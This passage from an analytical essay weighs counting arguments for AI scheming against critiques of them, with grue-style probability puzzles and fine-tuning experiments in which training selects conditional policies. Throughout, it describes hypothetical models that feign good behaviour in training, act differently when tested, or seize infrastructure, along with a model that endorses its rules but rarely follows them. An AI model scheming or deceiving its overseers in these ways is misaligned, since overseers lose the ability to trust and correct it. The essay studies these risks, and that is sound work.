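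Nobody had added those words to the instruction. An engineer could have added them, but then the model would have had to apply "legitimate" correctly, and a model disposed to avoid shutdown could have produced an argument about that word too. The reading changed because the model was trained on how to act in many other situations. This is close to McDowell's point about the hiker and the signpost, that training in a custom lets explanations stop. The analogy is limited because the model learned its custom from a fixed set of texts, and we can still ask which custom those texts taught.

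Some of these failures may not be failures of interpretation. In one version of the trading experiment, Baines and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning and trained it by reinforcement learning. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

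The model that had 2 percent of its examples changed showed a similar pattern. In conversation, it discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the model without those changes did. When it had to choose a crew, it followed the charter in 13 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the other model. An engineer who checked her specification by asking the model about it would have missed this difference. A person or a model can explain a rule correctly without following it.

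A written specification also can't supply an intention that its writer doesn't have. Li and colleagues decided in advance which value their cheese examples should express, so there was a right way for each model to generalize. Suppose an engineer had collected the same preferences from a survey of shoppers, without thinking about why people held them. Fine-tuning on them would still affect the model's answers about art and politics, in ways that depended on the texts it had seen before. If a colleague asked her whether the model was now wrong about fashion, she would have to decide how she wanted it to generalize before she could answer.

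## The dispute over counting unintended goals

The engineer with the shoppers' survey risks little more than a model that gives odd answers about fashion. Some AI safety researchers worry about the same gap in systems that would be far more capable than today's and would act on their own. Their *counting argument* is that many goals fit any set of training examples, that people would want a powerful system to have only a few of these goals, and that it will therefore probably end up with one of the others.

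### From many goals to a likely one

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, examined a counting argument about *scheming*, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A few months later, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published by AI Optimists.

Suppose a model wants the world to contain as many lighthouses as possible, and knows that it is in training. If its trainers noticed this goal, they would change it, so its best plan may be to give them exactly the answers they want until it is free to build lighthouses. Such scheming would also suit a model that wants as many violins as possible, so a very wide range of goals can earn high reward. A model that doesn't scheme earns high reward only if its goal is fairly close to what the trainers reward.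 In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers, and so, according to the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

A schemer would be harder to correct than the CoinRun agent, because it would go to the coin wherever the designer put it.

Carlsmith set out this strict version without endorsing it. He preferred a "hazy" version, which is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and earn high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it. He admitted that this was "not especially principled", but thought that most arguments for expecting scheming relied on some version of the counting argument.

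Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a broader claim, which doesn't depend on scheming, around the time of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would steer toward something other than what its makers trained it to steer toward because "there are many ways to perform well in training." They expect AIs built with methods like today's to have preferences very different from human ones, and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them once they are powerful enough. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on extended metaphor, never laying out its premises clearly, and offering no theory that data could refute.

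At least one part of the book's case can be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI's preferences may be so chaotic that two training runs would give different results. The hundred copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained differed widely on sentences where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, but all of them failed on the passive ones. Other researchers have found that separately trained networks can be so alike inside that one can use another's internal representations without extra training. Some features of a trained network are therefore predictable and others aren't, and nobody has shown which kind an advanced system's goals would be.

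### The same count applied to addition

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas a network that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorize, so we should expect training to produce one.

They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Of the functions that get all 992 right, roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 also gets at least half of the other pairs right. Yet trained networks do learn to add pairs they were not trained on.

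Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an added reward for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing gives 50 percent. A normally trained network scored 98.5 percent. The bad networks had weights close to those of the normal one, but ordinary training did not lead to them.

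The parody succeeds against any argument that counts functions and treats them all as equally likely. Wolpert's theorem uses the same assumption of equal likelihood, and one reason it fails for neural networks is the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That doesn't follow from the parody, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. A figure that low needs direct evidence that training disfavors schemers, which they offer only very briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

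### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and other defenders of counting say the parody counts the wrong things. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The defenders propose counting the settings, or the programs those settings implement.

Suppose a network can hold one megabyte of program, or 8 million bits. A program that stores the training answers in a table might use half of this. The other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. A program that adds might take one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so there are 2^7,992,000 of these. The adding programs outnumber the tables by 2^3,992,000 to one. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalize, and they do. The count is Solomonoff's preference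 for short programs in another form, since each extra bit a program needs halves the number of ways to fill the rest.

The same method applies to programs that add correctly in training and do something else afterward. Such a program needs a test for whether it is in training. If the test takes 100 bits, these programs are 2^100 times rarer than those that always add. Describing the other behavior does not make them rarer still. If the description takes 50 bits, each specific program is 2^50 times rarer, but there are 2^50 such programs to count.

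For an adding program, 100 bits are enough to decide the question. Defenders of the counting argument say that a highly capable model is different, because it will already have learned to recognize its situation and plan ahead, so using those abilities to scheme might take very few extra bits. The intended goal, meanwhile, might take many bits to state. If it takes 300, only one in 2^300 ways of filling a 300-bit space for a goal will state it, and on this argument a capable schemer could have almost any of the others.

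This fixes the arithmetic but adds assumptions. Scheming also takes computation, because the model has to keep track of both its own goal and the goal it should appear to have, and a learner that favors fast programs would penalize that. Defenders concede that nobody understands the weights of large networks well enough to do the count on them directly. The calculation assumes that the goal is stored in its own part of the program, and that the rest of the program reads and pursues it.

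Belrose and Pope reject that last picture. They think that a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people describe the resulting pattern as a goal. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling separate reusable parts, and an engine that could pursue any goal would have to carry a lot of information that is useless for its current one. The CoinRun agent gives their view some support, because its moves suggested one goal and its reward estimates another. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behavior. Someone who wants to go to New York books a flight because she has that goal in mind and sees that the flight will achieve it. An AI that plans as people do would have goals in the same sense.

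Belrose and Pope use a puzzle by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which resembles Quine's rabbit, to show where the other view leads. A frog snaps at flies, and nearly all the small black dots in the air around its pond are flies. Natural selection rewards snapping at either equally, so it doesn't settle whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. They say the question has no precise answer and that selection can work without one. It only has to produce animals that do the right thing in the situations they are likely to meet, and they think the same holds for training an AI.

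That is a sensible standard, but it assumes that training covers the situations an AI is likely to meet. One reader pointed out that South Korea's birth rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Human desires led people to have plenty of children in the conditions that shaped those desires, but people with much the same desires now choose to have few.

### Where training rewards the intended goal

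The strongest reply to the parody doesn't depend on counting. Being good at arithmetic, planning or understanding text improves a model's results on almost every task, so nearly every example pushes it toward such abilities, including examples that its trainers designed badly. But having the intended goal improves results only when a model with another goal would act differently. If the training set contains no such cases, it doesn't push the model toward the intended goal. Mistakes in the trainers' scores can push it away from that goal, for instance when raters prefer flattery to honest answers.

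Mistakes in ability also tend to show up later. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When it uses a wrong logarithm to design a bridge, the result won't agree with its other calculations, and it can trace the error. Now suppose the model has learned to value both being kind to people and making them depend on it. The second desire doesn't make any calculation fail, and noticing it gives the model no reason to remove it unless the model already cares about something that the desire conflicts with.

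The addition experiment therefore provides little evidence about goals. It shows that training finds a general method when the examples reward one. Belrose and Pope could still point to cases where models generalized beyond the examples as people wanted. Language models whose instruction training was in English also follow instructions in other languages, although that training was consistent with obeying only English instructions. Models usually don't learn the many possible rules of this sort. But following an instruction in French is unlikely to conflict with anything else the model has learned, so this is weak evidence about cases where goals conflict.

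### Two emeralds and three priors

Belrose and Pope think counting arguments fail because they rely on the *principle of indifference*, which says to give each possibility equal probability if there is no reason to favor any. People can divide up the possibilities in different ways, and the probabilities can change depending on which division they use.

Neth (2026) shows this in *Gruesome predictions* with two emeralds, each either green or blue. The possible sequences are green then green (GG), green then blue (GB), blue then green (BG), and blue then blue (BB). Here, a stone is grue if it is green and comes first, or blue and comes second. It is bleen if it is blue and comes first, or green and comes second. So both stones are grue in GB, both are bleen in BG, and GG and BB each contain one grue stone and one bleen stone.

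| What gets equal probability | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green, if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each possible number of green stones (0, 1 or 2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each possible number of grue stones (0, 1 or 2) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column is the probability of GG divided by the probability of GG or GB. In the second row, for instance, this is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. Someone who treats all sequences alike learns nothing about the second stone from the first. Someone indifferent about the number of green stones expects the second to be green, and someone indifferent about the number of grue stones expects it to be blue. All three followed the principle, and all three thought green and blue equally likely before seeing any stone.

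One way to exclude the third prior is to require that the probability of a sequence of stones not depend on the order of its colors. The grue prior violates this because, with three stones, it gives green-blue-blue a probability of 1/4 and blue-blue-green only 1/12. But a speaker of the grue language can instead require that the probability not depend on the order of grue and bleen, which excludes the second prior. Neth's best reason for preferring the ordinary version comes from the situation rather than the language. Someone is picking emeralds at random, and their colors don't depend on when anyone looks at them.

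That reason is much less secure for an advanced AI. An emerald's color doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined it, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during tests.

The probability of the intended goal also depends on how we list the goals. If we list the CoinRun goals as "go to the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall", and count each equally, the intended goal has a probability of 1/3. If we list only "the intended goal" and "some other goal", its probability is 1/2, and if we also count every grue-like mixture of goals, it is almost zero. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes this point with a famous puzzle, which asks how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equal-sided triangle inside the circle. The puzzle has no answer until we say how the line is drawn. The chance is 1/3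 if we pick two points on the edge, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint anywhere inside the circle.

In reply to the post, a defender of counting argued that almost any way of spreading probability over goals leaves very little for goals friendly to people, unless one adds specific information that favors them. The post's writer answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Training also adds specific information, through a huge amount of human text and many scored answers. The two sides disagree about how much that information favors the intended goal, and no initial count can settle the question.

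Carlsmith defends a more modest use of counts. Suppose we know only that a stranger ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Most of us would guess that he ate Chinese food. If we then learned that he had also gone golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we would have little reason to change that guess. Carlsmith compares learning that networks generalize to learning that the stranger golfed. He adds that real evidence about the stranger's tastes would quickly outweigh the count.

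Counting restaurants is a reasonable way to guess where someone ate dinner because we also know that restaurants of different kinds serve roughly similar numbers of people. If the Indian restaurant seated half the city, counting restaurants would mislead us, and we would count seats instead. Nobody knows what the equivalent of seats is for goals. Counting goals can therefore justify taking an unintended goal seriously as a possibility, but it can't show how probable that goal is.

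### Training that selects among policies

If the initial weights matter so much, it helps to see what training does to them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built models whose starting mixture they knew because they had set it themselves.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts of two characters responding to multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were otherwise identical. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the reverse. Both begin by giving their name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each of them about half the time.

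The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original Gemma's 65 percent, and its accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero. Training on B instead produced the opposite result. The model could answer the questions under either label, so the training had changed which character it used rather than its abilities.

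A simple model of the process explains why. Let each policy i have an adjustable score η_i, and let the model use that policy with probability

w_i = e^(η_i) / (the sum of e^(η_j) over all policies).

Training then changes η_i at the rate w_i × (r_i − R), where r_i is the policy's average reward in training and R is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best one die out. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with the larger share pulls further ahead, because the model uses it more often and so training reinforces it more.

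Suppose that a model has a 20 percent chance of behaving well everywhere, a 30 percent chance of behaving well only in training, and a 50 percent chance of behaving badly everywhere. The first two policies earn a reward of 1 in training, and the third earns nothing. By the time training has reduced the probability of the third to 1 percent, the first is at about 17 percent and the second at about 82. Training has magnified a small initial preference for the second policy over the first, which no example supported. A learner that followed Bayes' rule would have kept the first two at a ratio of two to three, just as the jewelers' green stones left the ratio between green and grue unchanged.

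An experiment with dates shows an effect of this kind. Three policies produced 80, 15 and 5 percent of its transcripts. They answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled 2025, which the second and third policies answer equally well. The model ended up using the second policy 81 percent of the time, so the ratio of the second to the third rose from three to one in the transcripts to at least four to one. Further training on questions labeled 2026 brought the third policy to 96 percent. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, as expected, since none of the policies answered them.

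The most important assumption in these experiments is the choice of policies. Neither Alice nor Bob answers under both labels, so the mixture contained no policy that behaved well everywhere for training to select. The same was true of a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels. Training on three labels reduced the model's accuracy on the other three to zero. The "bad conduct" was only a refusal to answer, and in most of the experiments an explicit label marked which situation the model was in.

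Barzdukas and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions one at a time. They got the same pattern with three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels. They found it hard to relax several conditions at once. They present the results as proof that such failures can happen, but don't claim that ordinary training produces mixtures like these. The results show that success in training can hide, and even strengthen, a policy that fails elsewhere, but they don't support a count of goals.

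### Cases that nobody can safely test

Someone can eventually test whether emeralds are grue by looking at one after t. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes cases where the equivalent test is too dangerous. Suppose a system could take control of important infrastructure, and its makers are relying on it not to. They can find out what it will do only by giving it the chance, and if it takes control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

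He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People trust close friends who have never had an easy opportunity to kill them, and engineers landed astronauts on the moon without rehearsing the whole mission. A system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one. Researchers can test AI systems on safe inputs far more thoroughly than psychologists can test people, and see how changes to the training affect the results. But as systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test them in. And if a system is trying to hide its aims, its good behavior on safe inputs is weak evidence of what it will do on dangerous ones.

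Evidence about the learner's bias therefore has to substitute for some of the missing tests. Those who expect unintended goals would have good reason to reconsider if capable models, trained in ordinary ways and able to recognize a test, kept behaving as intended in harmless situations that their training didn't cover, and did so more reliably as they grew more capable. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers could read a model's policy from its weights and found that its behavior didn't depend on whether it was in training.

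Belrose and Pope's side would have good reason to reconsider if a model developed a conditional policy like Alice's without being taught one. Their claim that networks resist abrupt changes of behavior can also be tested. The fine-tuned Gemma learned from 1,500 transcripts to change its behavior based on a single letter, so such changes are not hard to teach, though that doesn't show that they would arise in training without being taught. It would be more worrying for them if a large model failed the way the CoinRun agent did, received a few corrective examples, and then behaved well only in situations that resembled those examples.
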